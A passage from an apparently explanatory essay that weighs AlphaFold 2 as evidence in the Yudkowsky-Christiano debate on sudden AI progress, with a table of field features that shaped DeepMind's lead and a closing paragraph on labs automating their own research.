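AlphaFold 2 weakens two of Shah's reasons for choosing a low figure. He argued that AI has no equivalent of the new physics behind nuclear weapons, and that a field 60 years old has probably used up its easy gains. Protein structure prediction was about as old and needed no new physics, yet its accuracy still jumped. Shah also pointed out that predicting a jump at exactly the human level is more specific than predicting a jump at some point, and one case from biology does little to weaken that argument.

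Yudkowsky's strongest argument is that AlphaFold 2 came from many ideas with scattered precedents, which only DeepMind knew how to combine. DeepMind's ablation tests support the claim that many ideas contributed, since no single component explains the gain. One team assembled the pieces years before anyone else would have, even though the field had a public score, decades of published work and many able competitors.

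Christiano's strongest reply is that the jump came in a field with little investment, and that it gave DeepMind neither lasting control nor large profits. This history does not contradict his forecast about the world economy, because that forecast concerns AI as a whole.

### Where the comparison could carry over

Several features of protein structure prediction shaped both the size of DeepMind's lead and its short life:

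| Feature | Effect on DeepMind's lead | Where it might hold in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear score | The team could test many ideas and keep those that worked | Mathematics with checkable proofs; programming with automatic tests |
| Public data | A newcomer could start level with veterans, and imitators could later do the same | Fields where the best data are not private |
| Little industrial investment | One well-funded team could try designs that nobody else was testing | Neglected specialities more than mainstream language models |
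| A slow route from result to product | Others caught up before the lead could pay | Drugs and other regulated products |

A sudden lead is more likely in a field with a clear score and little investment. Public data tends to shorten the lead, so a company with private data might stay ahead for longer than DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2. Heavy investment across AI makes a repeat less likely on the tasks that every large developer is working on, but it reduces the chance less where only one of them has tried the right approach.

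AI research differs from protein prediction in the last row of the table. A laboratory that found a much better way to automate its own research could use it the same day, without clinical trials or a regulator's permission. A lead of seven months might then be enough to build a larger one. Alexander also reports Christiano's answer that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so the speed-up should be visible early. AlphaFold 2 doesn't test this, because better protein structures did not help DeepMind build the next AlphaFold much faster.
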